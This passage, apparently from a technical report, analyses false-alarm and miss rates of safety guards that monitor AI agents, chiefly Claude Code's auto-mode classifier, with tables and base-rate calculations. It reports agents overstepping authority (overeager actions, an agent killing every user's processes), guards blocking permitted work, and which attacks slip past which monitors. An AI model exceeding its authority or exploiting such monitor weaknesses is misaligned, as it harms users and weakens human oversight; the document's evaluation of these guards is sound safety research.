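| AgentSpec | Each action | 3.68% | 79.9% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 74.92% | 22.5% |

Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, raised false alarms on 8 tasks when it checked the instruction and on 55 when it checked the plan, a far larger increase than chance would produce. Wang and colleagues suggest that the action words in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. For example, a plan for making a salad may begin with picking up a knife.

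The stricter-looking position didn't give more protection on average, since the miss rate rose as well. Llama Guard's miss rate ranged from 16% to 67% across attacks when it read the instruction, but only from 42% to 52% when it read the plan. The 67% was for an attack that rewrites a harmful request in innocent words, and the plan check did better on that attack, missing 52%. A check on the plan seems to depend less on how the attacker phrases the request.

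The instruction check's false-alarm rate may also be low partly because only the unsafe instructions contained jailbreak wording, which allowed the same kind of shortcut as Mozilla.ai's test. The guard might block harmless tasks set in a fictional scenario far more often than 2.68% of the time.

Adding the camera image to the input of EMBGuard, a classifier for embodied agents, cut its false-alarm rate on plans from 26.76% to 18.12%. The share of safe tasks that the agent completed rose from 45.15% to 50.67%, compared with 61.87% without a classifier. Completion rose less than false alarms fell because the agent failed many of the newly allowed tasks.

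Adding the image cut EMBGuard's false-alarm rate by about a third but raised its miss rate from 40.3% to 69.4%. That is worse than the result of making the text-only version more lenient. A developer could get the same false-alarm rate by ignoring a random third of the text-only version's alarms. Its catch rate would then fall from 59.7% to about 40%, but the version with the image caught only 30.6%. On these tasks, then, the image made EMBGuard worse at telling unsafe plans from safe ones, as well as less likely to raise an alarm.

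Llama Guard does better on the same calculation. With GPT-4o as the planner, the image lowered its false-alarm rate on plans from 21.67% to 11.71%. It then caught 34% of unsafe episodes, slightly more than the 30% it would have caught if alarms had been ignored at random to get the same reduction. For this guard, the image had mostly the same effect as raising the threshold.

Wang and colleagues propose that the picture, which mostly shows ordinary household objects, dilutes the warning signs in the text. They didn't test this explanation, but the miss rate rose with both classifiers, in both positions and with both planners. An image can reveal a hazard that the text never mentions, such as a candle next to a curtain, but these two classifiers didn't use the extra information well.

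Guards that check an agent at the same point can have very different false-alarm rates. AgentSpec and RoboSafe both check every action, but AgentSpec stopped about 4% of safe tasks and RoboSafe stopped 75%. AgentSpec matches actions against fixed rules, while RoboSafe has a language model write safety conditions for the situation. Wang and colleagues consider those conditions overly sensitive. With RoboSafe in place, the agent completed only 20.74% of the safe tasks. RoboSafe had the fewest misses of any guard in the study, but it stopped too many safe tasks for most people to accept.

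### The same guard after a change of version

A guard that reads an agent's output has to be tested again when the agent's model changes, because its false-alarm rate can change even if the guard stays the same. Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-4o in place of DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. Llama Guard's false-alarm rate on instructions stayed at 2.68%, as expected, because it read the same instructions before either planner ran. Its rate on plans rose from 18.39% to 21.67%, EMBGuard's from 26.76% to 31.10%, and RoboSafe's rate on actions from 74.92% to 91.00%.

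The miss rate can shift more than the false-alarm rate. MADRA, a guard in which several language models debate whether an instruction is dangerous, missed 22% of unsafe episodes with GPT-4o as the planner and 48% with DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues attribute this to attacks that adapt to the planner. That can't be the whole explanation, because MADRA's miss rate also rose from 30% to 61% under an attack that only puts a made-up context in front of the request. Llama Guard's miss rate on the same attack was almost the same with both planners (37.8% and 38.3%). Something in MADRA itself may have differed between the two sets of runs, or its debates may give unstable verdicts.

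Further training can change a guard's rates much more. TS-Guard is Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning on labelled agent steps. In strict mode on the AgentDojo steps, this training lowered the false-alarm rate from 78% to 7.4% and the catch rate from 99% to 89%. Mou and colleagues took the training steps from other sources, so TS-Guard hadn't just memorised the test. They observe that untrained models tend to call a harmless action unsafe when an attacker's instruction appears anywhere in the history, even if the agent isn't following it. In ablation tests, they reduced false alarms by training the guard to judge separately whether the request was harmful and whether the action was linked to an attack.

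Guards that follow a written policy can change without any training. The Auto-review policy in Codex is in the product's open-source repository, and OpenAI lets companies and individual users customise it. One company might tell the reviewer to reject every deletion on a shared server, while another might allow deletions in a test environment. Their denial rates could differ widely even if they ran the same release of Codex on the same actions. To reproduce a published rate for such a guard, a customer would need the test cases, the policy text, and the names of the reviewing model and the agent's model.

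## One product, two results: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow the agent's actions. In March 2026 Anthropic reported a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for this classifier. In April an independent group measured 31.9%, about eighty times as high. The two teams tested nearly the same classifier, and their papers contain enough detail to trace much of the gap to how they measured the rate.

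The rates matter to more people now than they did in March. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature as a research preview on 24 March, and Anthropic opened it to all users on 10 July. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default, so many people now use the guard without choosing it.

### Which actions the classifier reviews

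Claude Code lets some actions through without review. These include the use of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and actions that the user has exempted with a narrow rule. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can check those through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

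The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that decides, without reasoning, whether to block an action, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the filter allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the model reads the same material again with instructions to reason carefully, and this second decision determines whether the action is blocked. Because the classifier blocks an action only if both stages decide to block it, the second stage can only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate, unlike an extra layer in the stacked guards described earlier.

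Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic also tried a version that received only tool calls. It missed the fewest overeager actions (actions in which an agent exceeds its authority while trying to help), but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. A version that received everything missed more overeager actions. With the chosen design, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the job's number, the classifier can't check where the number came from.

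When the gate blocks an action, it sends the reason back to the agent, which can try another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user takes over. Anthropic writes that after a false alarm, the agent therefore usually has to retry once, but can still finish the task.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of cases.

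| Test set | Cases | Measure | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cleared about 810 of the filter's 850 false alarms, or 95%. It also let through about a ninth of the overeager actions the filter had caught, which lowered the catch rate from 93.4% to 83%. Ignoring 95% of the filter's alarms at random would have lowered the catch rate to about 4%, so on these cases the reasoning stage was good at telling false alarms from correct ones.

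A rate of 0.4% on 10,000 calls is about 40 false alarms, with a Wilson interval of 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it corresponds to 9 of only 52 actions, with an interval of 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of actions out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so it may be an average over repeated runs, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

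Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions, choosing ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the set excludes oversteps that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same oversteps that people miss, its real miss rate is higher than 17%.

The post doesn't explain how Anthropic decided that the 10,000 calls were harmless, or say whether they include calls that skip the classifier. If they do, the false-alarm rate among reviewed calls is higher than 0.4%, but no higher than about 2.4%. The filter flagged 850 calls, and Anthropic writes that most actions clear the filter, so more than 1,700 calls must have reached it. Forty false alarms in 1,700 calls is 2.4%.

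### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to test the gate where permission is hardest to judge. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The wording ranged from an exact command to a hint such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The requests also varied in how many objects they might cover and in whether they concerned a low-risk or a high-risk environment, such as a development or a production queue.

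An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out each request once, in an isolated container with simulated tools. It made 253 attempts to change something. Each request had a list of authorised targets, derived from the ticket number, the owner and the environment, and Claude Opus compared every action with the list for that request. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with Claude Opus on 44.

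| | Blocked | Allowed after review | Allowed without review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions | 22 | 47 | 42 | 111 |
| Unsafe actions | 27 | 64 | 51 | 142 |
| Total | 49 | 111 | 93 | 253 |

The 93 actions in the third column were file edits inside the project. The 22 false alarms are 19.8% of all 111 harmless actions, but 31.9% of the 69 that the classifier reviewed. The miss rate is 81.0% for all unsafe actions and 70.3% for those reviewed. The rates for all actions measure what a user of auto mode would experience on these requests, while the rates for reviewed actions measure the classifier's own performance.

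The gate blocked harmless actions more often in high-risk environments (16 of 46, or 34.8%) than in low-risk ones (6 of 65, or 9.2%). Service restarts accounted for 13 of these 22 false alarms. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 29.5% for restarts, but that figure divides the 13 by all 44 restart actions, including four unsafe ones. Under the paper's own definition, which excludes unsafe actions, the rate is 13 of 40, or 32.5%.

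Ji and colleagues add that the agent often retried a blocked restart, and every retry counted as a new action and often as a new false alarm. The retries inflate the count of 22 false alarms but seem to have little effect on the rate. Without the restarts, there are 9 false alarms among about 30 reviewed harmless actions, still about 30%.

### Accounting for the gap

Chance can't explain the difference between 0.4% and 31.9%. The higher rate is based on only 69 harmless actions, but its Wilson interval is still 22% to 44%, and allowing for retries and shared prompts would not widen it nearly enough to include 0.4%. A version change is also unlikely to be the cause, since the two sets of results appeared within weeks of each other.

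The choice of which actions to count probably explains much of the gap between the two rates. Counting only reviewed actions raises the stress test's rate from 19.8% to 31.9%, a factor of 1.6, and could raise Anthropic's from 0.4% to at most 2.4%, a factor of 6. But Ji and colleagues also left out read-only actions, such as listing a folder, while Anthropic's 10,000 are tool calls of any kind. Suppose the agent in the stress test had made ten harmless read-only calls in each of the 127 sessions that finished, and the gate had let them all through. Counting those 1,270 calls would lower the rate to 1.6%, with the same 22 false alarms. It would take about 42 such calls per session to lower it to 0.4%. The effect of leaving out reads is unknown without their actual number, but it could be larger than any other.

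Difficulty also matters. Most of an employee's tool calls are routine, but the stress test puts authorised and forbidden targets side by side, with names that differ by a few characters. In the earlier score model, raising the mean score of harmless cases by 2.2 standard deviations would produce the whole gap with no change to the guard, but this shows only that difficulty could explain the gap. The comparison of low-risk and high-risk environments is better evidence of its effect, because the rate rose almost fourfold when the same kinds of request moved to a riskier setting.

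Anthropic's figures also limit how common such hard cases can have been in its traffic. If the gate blocked 31.9% of them, as it did in the stress test, about 125 would account for all 40 false alarms in the 10,000 calls. At most about 1.3% of the calls can therefore have been as difficult, on average, as the reviewed actions in the stress test.

Wrong labels explain less of the gap. The person checking the labels disagreed on 12% of the sample, and 12% of the 69 reviewed actions labeled harmless is about 8. If all 8 were really unsafe and the gate had blocked every one, 14 false alarms would remain among 61 actions, or 23%. This probably overstates the effect of wrong labels, since all six disagreements in the sample concerned file edits, most of which the classifier doesn't review. In Anthropic's data, any harmful calls counted as harmless among the 10,000 would probably have inflated the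 0.4%, by the label-error formula given earlier, so correcting them would widen the gap.

A check on another benchmark supports this. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged 106 actions that a set of rules had already labelled authorised or not. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and on 72 of those the majority agreed with the rules. In all six disagreements, the majority accepted an action that the rules had forbidden. If the rules in the stress test err in the same direction, the actions they label harmless really are harmless, and some of the 27 blocks counted as correct were false alarms.

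The two evaluations also differ in what they count as consent, which is harder to adjust for. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. By that standard, a user who remarks that a job "could use attention" hasn't authorised anyone to cancel it, so blocking the cancellation is correct. The stress test counts the cancellation as authorised and the block as a false alarm. A quarter of its requests are worded this vaguely. But Ji and colleagues found no clear trend in the error rates as the wording became vaguer, which suggests that the difference in standards isn't the main reason the results differ.

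The tests also differ in prevalence. Unsafe actions made up 56% of the actions in the stress test but are presumably rare among employees' ordinary calls. This difference could affect the false-alarm rates indirectly, though neither team measured the effect. The classifier sees the earlier tool calls in a session, so a harmless action may look worse after an unsafe one.

Ji and colleagues write that the difference in miss rates shows "workload sensitivity, not a flaw in Anthropic's measurement", and they warn against applying their results to production traffic. The same reasoning holds for the false-alarm rates.

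### How well the guard separated safe from unsafe actions

In the stress test, the classifier blocked 27 of the 91 unsafe actions it reviewed (29.7%) and 22 of the 69 harmless ones (31.9%). These rates can be compared without a second benchmark. On this set as a whole, the classifier didn't distinguish unsafe actions from harmless ones, and blocking three in ten actions at random would have worked about as well. Of the classifier's 49 blocks, 55% were correct, which is close to the 57% of reviewed actions that were unsafe.

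With so few actions, that result does not rule out some ability. If the actions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 17 percentage points in the wrong direction to about 12 in the right direction. The actions came in clusters, so the true interval is wider.

The total also combines four kinds of task with very different proportions of unsafe actions. The paper reports which kinds involved unreviewed file edits and how many edits there were, so the reviewed actions can be separated by kind of task. The table gives ranges because two of the edits can't be assigned to one kind with certainty.

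| Task | Unsafe reviewed actions blocked | Harmless reviewed actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 30 (50%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| Deleting branches | 5 of 22 (23%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 (25%) | 13 of 38–40 (about a third) |
| Deleting stored files | 6 of 35 (17%) | 1 of 2–4 |

The classifier may have been somewhat able to tell unsafe job cancellations from harmless ones, as it blocked half of the unsafe ones and about a third of the harmless ones. This doesn't show in the overall figures because most of the harmless actions were restarts, which it blocked often, and many of the unsafe ones were deletions of stored files, which it blocked rarely. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. A much larger test of the same design could show whether the classifier is poor at all such requests or only at some.

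The March figures left a very different impression. The gate caught 83% of overeager actions and stopped 0.4% of ordinary calls, but those rates come from different collections. The 52 overeager actions include forced changes to shared code, and most of the 10,000 ordinary calls were probably nothing like that. Telling these two groups apart is much easier than telling one user's old job from another's. Mozilla.ai's test has a more serious form of this problem, because it took its attacks from emails and its harmless cases from chat prompts.

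Ji and colleagues also ran the same 128 requests without the gate, and the agent finished 38 tasks safely, compared with 42 with the gate. The gain came from restarts, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19 of 32. Ji and colleagues credit the classifier with blocking unauthorised restarts in production, but according to the action counts, it made only one correct block among the restarts. The agent attempted each request only once in each condition, so some of the improvement may be ordinary variation between runs.

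### The August 2026 evidence

When Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August, it argued that people are poor at reviewing permission prompts, the job the classifier takes over. Users approved 93% of prompts according to its March post and 97% according to the August one. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful user would also approve. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. But people may reject a plan because they want something different, which is seldom a reason to refuse a single command.

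A controlled study gives much stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
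|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. This is a fair comparison of catch rates because both judged the same cases, and a split of 800 to 6 can't be chance. The testers also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

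They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than in their normal work. The commands were also designed to look dangerous, so the 89% can't be compared with the 83% from March to show that the guard improved.

The study doesn't measure false alarms. A classifier that refused every command would have caught all 1,053. To show that auto mode has better judgement than the testers, and isn't merely stricter, Anthropic would also have to report how many harmless commands auto mode and the testers each refused in the same sessions. Some testers saw more than fifty prompts, so they must have answered many about harmless commands, and Anthropic may already have the testers' half of this data in its records.

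By August, Anthropic had also strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. It used results from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that had inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

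Anthropic's post gives no false-alarm rate for the new version, and the rate could be higher or lower than before. The classifier now receives information on whether a repository is public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work, which should help it approve harmless actions. But it must also never approve certain actions, even at the user's request, and some of those requests will be legitimate. The closest figure in the post is that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a denial, but this counts both correct and mistaken blocks.

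The August post also reports how often severe harm occurred in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The post also describes a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no gate, so the test could barely measure what the gate adds.

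### A later false-alarm rate

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) gives a newer figure, though for a modified guard. The study used 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same files, request and command, but the program the command runs does harm in only one of them. Auto mode blocked the necessary command at least once in 4 of the 102 harmless tasks, or 3.9% (Wilson interval 1.5% to 9.7%).

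The researchers ran auto mode through the official Claude Code software with its own rules, but they replaced the classifier's model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and ran the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash. The 3.9% is therefore a result for Anthropic's rules as applied by another company's model. It is also a share of tasks, while Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of tool calls. Comparing the two figures can't show whether auto mode's false-alarm rate has risen or fallen since March.

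It can be compared with the other rates that Wu and colleagues measured on the same 102 tasks.

| Guard | Harmless tasks with a block | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 67.6% |
| Caper (the researchers' own system) | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 69.6% |
| Auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.9% | 62.7% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 15.7% | 62.7% |

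Qwen3Guard's 0% doesn't show that it works well, because it blocked nothing, harmless or dangerous. TS-Guard, which did well on the AgentDojo steps, blocked the key command in 8.8% of the harmless tasks and 8.8% of the dangerous ones. Most of these guards judge the text of a request and a command, which is the same for both tasks in a pair. Caper instead runs each command in a sandbox, shows the reviewing model what changed, and undoes the command if the model rejects it. Caper did far better than the others, but its designers also built the test, which targets the weakness Caper addresses.

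In a further experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed the commands under Caper's instructions, with the full dialogue but without the report of what had changed, and blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. Inside auto mode, the same model blocked 3.9%. This shows how much a guard's instructions matter, though they may not account for all of the difference, because the two set-ups also used different agent software. Either way, a guard's false-alarm rate is hard to predict from its model alone.

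### Production traffic or stress tests

The 0.4% rate is the better forecast for an engineer whose work resembles that of Anthropic's staff, because it comes from real sessions. The stress test's 31.9% can't replace it, because that rate depends on how many requests about production services the researchers wrote.

A stress test is better than a test on ordinary traffic at showing where a guard fails. Anthropic hasn't published which calls made up its forty or so false alarms. Ji and colleagues needed only 128 requests to show that the gate often stops authorised restarts in production, which a company that runs servers would want to know before turning on auto mode. They also published every prompt and the list of authorised targets, so anyone can repeat their test on a newer version, whereas only Anthropic can repeat the test on its employees' traffic.

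An organisation whose work is riskier than that of Anthropic's staff needs both figures to estimate its own false-alarm rate. If 1% of its harmless calls resembled the reviewed actions in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's traffic, the rate would be 0.99 × 0.4% + 0.01 × 31.9%, or about 0.7%. If 5% resembled the stress-test actions, the rate would be about 2%, and those calls would produce about four-fifths of the false alarms.

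## From a false-alarm rate to the burden in real use

A guard that blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions can still raise mostly false alarms. Harmless actions usually far outnumber harmful ones, so the few that the guard blocks can still outnumber the harmful actions it catches. The rate also doesn't measure how often the guard interrupts a session or whether the work gets finished, which users notice most.

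### Precision when harm is rare

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, follows from Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given harm into the probability of harm given an alarm. With prevalence π, catch rate r and false-alarm rate f:

precision = πr ÷ ( πr + (1 − π)f )

The numerator is the share of all actions that are harmful and blocked. The denominator is that share plus the share of all actions that are harmless and blocked.

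The table applies the formula to a million actions, using auto mode's March rates (f = 0.4%, r = 83%) and four invented values for prevalence. F1, a summary score common in benchmark papers, is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate.

| Prevalence | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% | 0.28 |
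| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 1 in 2 | 415,000 | 2,000 | 99.5% | 0.91 |

The guard is the same in every row. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases can truthfully report a precision of 99.5%, but five in six alarms will be wrong for a customer whose agents do something harmful once in a thousand actions. PIGuard, the guard that Mozilla.ai recommended, had a precision of 79% in a test with almost equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. With the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, its precision would be about 0.4% if 1 in 1,000 prompts were an attack.

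An alarm multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by r ÷ f, which is about 207 for these rates, so odds of 1 to 999 become roughly 1 to 5. For half the alarms to be correct at that prevalence, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.083%, about a fifth of its current value.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to programs that watch computer systems for break-ins. Its example is a small installation that each day writes a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the detector catches every intrusion, 66% of its alarms are correct at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are correct at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

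The catch rate affects precision far less. At the lower false-alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions still has a precision of 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how useful a detector can be. He recommended judging the false-alarm rate against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, because false alarms that are few relative to the number of harmless events may still far outnumber the real ones.

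Axelsson also doubted that anyone would act on such alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people lose trust in a device when half its alarms are false, although nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. Attackers can exploit this loss of trust, and Axelsson repeated old security lore that the best time to attack an alarm system is during normal operation, when staff are most used to false alarms.

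That worry applies when a person handles an agent guard's alarms. If the guard sends its denials back to the agent instead, nobody has to read them, and the number of false alarms matters more than their share of all alarms.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026 Snowflake, a cloud data company, published one of the few measurements of precision on real agent sessions. Its detector reads the whole record of a session and looks mainly for users who direct an agent towards an offensive or unauthorised goal. Reviewers examined 610 sessions the detector had flagged in a snapshot of internal data, checking original requests, the agent's actions, evidence of authorisation and outcomes.

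The reviewers confirmed 21 detections and found that 561 sessions were authorised engineering or security work. Two more were candidates, and 26 needed further context. The precision is therefore 3.4%, or 8.0% if all 28 unresolved sessions are harmful. The reviewers read about 29 sessions for each one they confirmed.

Most of the false alarms were hard benign cases, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing the context.

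The review can't yield a false-alarm rate because Snowflake doesn't say how many sessions the detector left unflagged. The detector flagged about 11% of harmless sessions if the 610 came from 5,000 sessions, but only about 0.1% if they came from 500,000. Snowflake declines to present the results as production accuracy, partly because the detector's flags determined which sessions the reviewers saw.

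In a second post, Snowflake reports running the detector on about 18,000 internal agent trajectories a day and flagging less than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. If harmful trajectories are rare, the false-alarm rate on this traffic can't be much above 0.2%, but the post doesn't give the share of flags that are correct. The two posts may describe different versions of the detector, so combining their figures gives only an illustration. With 36 flags a day and a precision of 3.4%, about one flag would be correct and 35 would be false. A security team could fairly call that detector noisy, even though it would almost never flag harmless work.

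Snowflake also ran the detector on about 12,000 trajectories from a control group of engineers, and it flagged three people. Reviewers confirmed one case, in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two people had been doing development work that resembled network scanning. The share of correct flags, one in three, is much higher than 3.4%, but it is based on people instead of sessions, and its Wilson interval runs from 6% to 79%.

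### How false alarms add up over a session

A user who starts a long task cares about the chance that the guard will interrupt it at least once. If each harmless action has a probability f of causing a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance that n actions pass without one is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False-alarm rate | 26 actions | 50 actions | 100 actions |
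|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.4% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2% | 41% | 64% | 87% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about a third of sessions with 100 reviewed actions contain at least one false alarm. File reads and routine edits that the guard never reviews don't count towards the 100.

False alarms are often not independent, because they cluster within a task. A session of n actions with a false-alarm rate of f per action has nf false alarms on average, whether or not they cluster. The share of sessions with at least one false alarm is nf divided by the average number of false alarms in those sessions. For 100 actions at 0.4%, nf is 0.4. If affected sessions have four false alarms on average, only 10% of sessions are affected, compared with 33% if false alarms were independent.

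False alarms can also cluster because users differ. Suppose that 90% of users do routine work with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the rest administer servers and have a rate of 3.1%. The overall rate is still 0.4%. In sessions of 100 actions, the guard interrupts about 10% of the routine sessions and 96% of the server sessions, or 18% of all sessions. That total is lower than the formula predicts, but the users who administer servers get a false alarm in nearly every session.

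Clusters of false alarms also matter for guards that stop after repeated denials, as auto mode does after three in a row. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of actions, the chance of a given three consecutive actions all being blocked would be about 1 in 16 million, but a single misread instruction could easily cause all three to be blocked.

### What the Gusto figure can show

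The formula helps interpret the report that about 10% of auto mode sessions at Gusto, a small-business software company, included a denial. The figure appears in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's product blog, which attributes it to a Gusto team's analysis of session transcripts. Vorwerck calls it "evidence the classifier is doing real work without dragging on legitimate tasks".

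The figure doesn't support either half of that claim. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and 26 reviewed actions per session, 10% of sessions would include a denial even if no agent attempted anything harmful, and all of those denials would be mistakes. A guard with no false alarms would produce the same 10%, with only correct denials, if it caught agents overstepping in a tenth of sessions.

The typical length of a session isn't public either. If denials are independent and occur in 10% of sessions, the denial rate per action is about 0.4% for sessions of 26 actions, but only about 0.1% for sessions of 100. Gusto would have to label a sample of denials to learn how many were right, and follow what happened to the task after each denial to learn whether it slowed legitimate work.

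Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer who found that the classifier's interventions made sense. This is some evidence that its denials were correct, but it is one person's recollection. The same engineer leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call himself. If his colleagues do the same, the 10% excludes much of the kind of work where Ji and colleagues found the most false alarms in their stress test.

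### The cost of one false alarm

When a denial goes back to the agent, the agent may only need to retry, as is usually the case in auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that even a rate of 0.4% would seriously harm long tasks if each false alarm ended the session. When Claude Code runs with no user to ask, it does end the run once repeated denials reach the limit.

When a guard pauses an agent to ask a person a question, the delay depends on whether anyone is there to answer. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. If a false alarm had paused that agent at 11 p.m., it would have prevented most of the night's work, while the same pause at 11 a.m. might have lasted a minute.

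Suppose a retry wastes one minute, a decision by a person ten minutes and an aborted run an hour. The table compares three imaginary guards over 1,000 harmless actions.

| Guard | False-alarm rate | After a false alarm | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2% | The agent retries | 20 | 20 minutes |
| F | 0.4% | A person decides | 4 | 40 minutes |
| G | 0.4% | The run ends | 4 | 240 minutes |

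Guard E raises five times as many false alarms as the others but wastes the least time, provided the retries work. If a share q of its false alarms still ends in a lost run, guard E wastes 20 × (1 + 60q) minutes. That is more than guard F wastes once q exceeds 1.7%, and more than guard G wastes once q exceeds 18%.

Retries can fail that often. The language-model guard that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested explains every block so that the agent can recover, but about a third of the legitimate episodes it interrupted failed without the guard ever approving an authorised call. If guard E lost a third of its runs this way, its 20 false alarms would take up 420 minutes, the most of the three guards.

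In one of those failures, the back office had already approved a customer's refund. The agent checked the approval, read the details back to the customer, got a clear yes and tried to issue the refund. The guard blocked the call three times because it required separate proof that someone had reviewed the claim. The agent then handed the customer to a human. The false alarm therefore led to two retries, took up a person's time and made the agent fail the task.

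A full comparison also has to include misses. If a false alarm costs c and a miss costs M, the expected cost per action is:

(1 − π)fc + πmM

where m is the miss rate. Take guard A from the earlier score model, with 1 harmful action in 1,000. Moving its threshold from 2.65 to 2.00 raises the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 2.3% and lowers the miss rate from 36.3% to 15.9%. Over a million actions, that adds about 19,000 false alarms and prevents 204 misses. The stricter setting is cheaper if a miss costs more than about 93 times as much as a false alarm. When a false alarm means a one-minute retry, a miss has to cost only about an hour and a half to justify the stricter setting. When it means ten minutes of a person's time, the miss has to cost over 15 hours. Making false alarms cheaper therefore lets a developer run the same guard more strictly.

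The calculation gives every false alarm the same weight, but people change their behaviour as interruptions accumulate. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule exempting some shell commands from permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. These users were avoiding manual prompts, not the classifier, but a classifier that often requires human approval gives people the same reason to switch it off. A disabled classifier raises no false alarms because it no longer flags any actions, including harmful ones.

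### Measured losses in completed work

Any estimate of the minutes each false alarm takes up is a guess until someone measures it. Several studies have measured how much less work agents finish with a guard in place.

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that checks every tool call against formal rules. Five language models each attempted 278 customer-service tasks. Without the guard, they completed 72.7%. When agents were told only that a denied call had not run, completion fell to 68.9%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). When they were also told which rule the call broke and given a hint, completion was 70.9%, which doesn't differ clearly from either of the other figures.

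Other counts are better evidence that the explanations helped. Agents that were denied without an explanation often repeated the same call, and one small model made 271 blocked attempts at 141 distinct actions. With explanations, blocked calls across all models fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that agents later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

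Most of these denials were correct under the company policies in the test, so the number of lost tasks doesn't measure the effect of false alarms alone. Of the 1,702 blocked calls, the closest to false alarms were 164 whose only violations were of two rules that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than in the original policy.

In a second test, agents could read records but not change them. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, though it stayed at about 75% in the telecom tasks, which rarely required a change. The guard applied its permissions correctly, but most users with a legitimate task that needed a change couldn't complete it. Those users would probably call the blocks false alarms, even though an administrator would call them correct.

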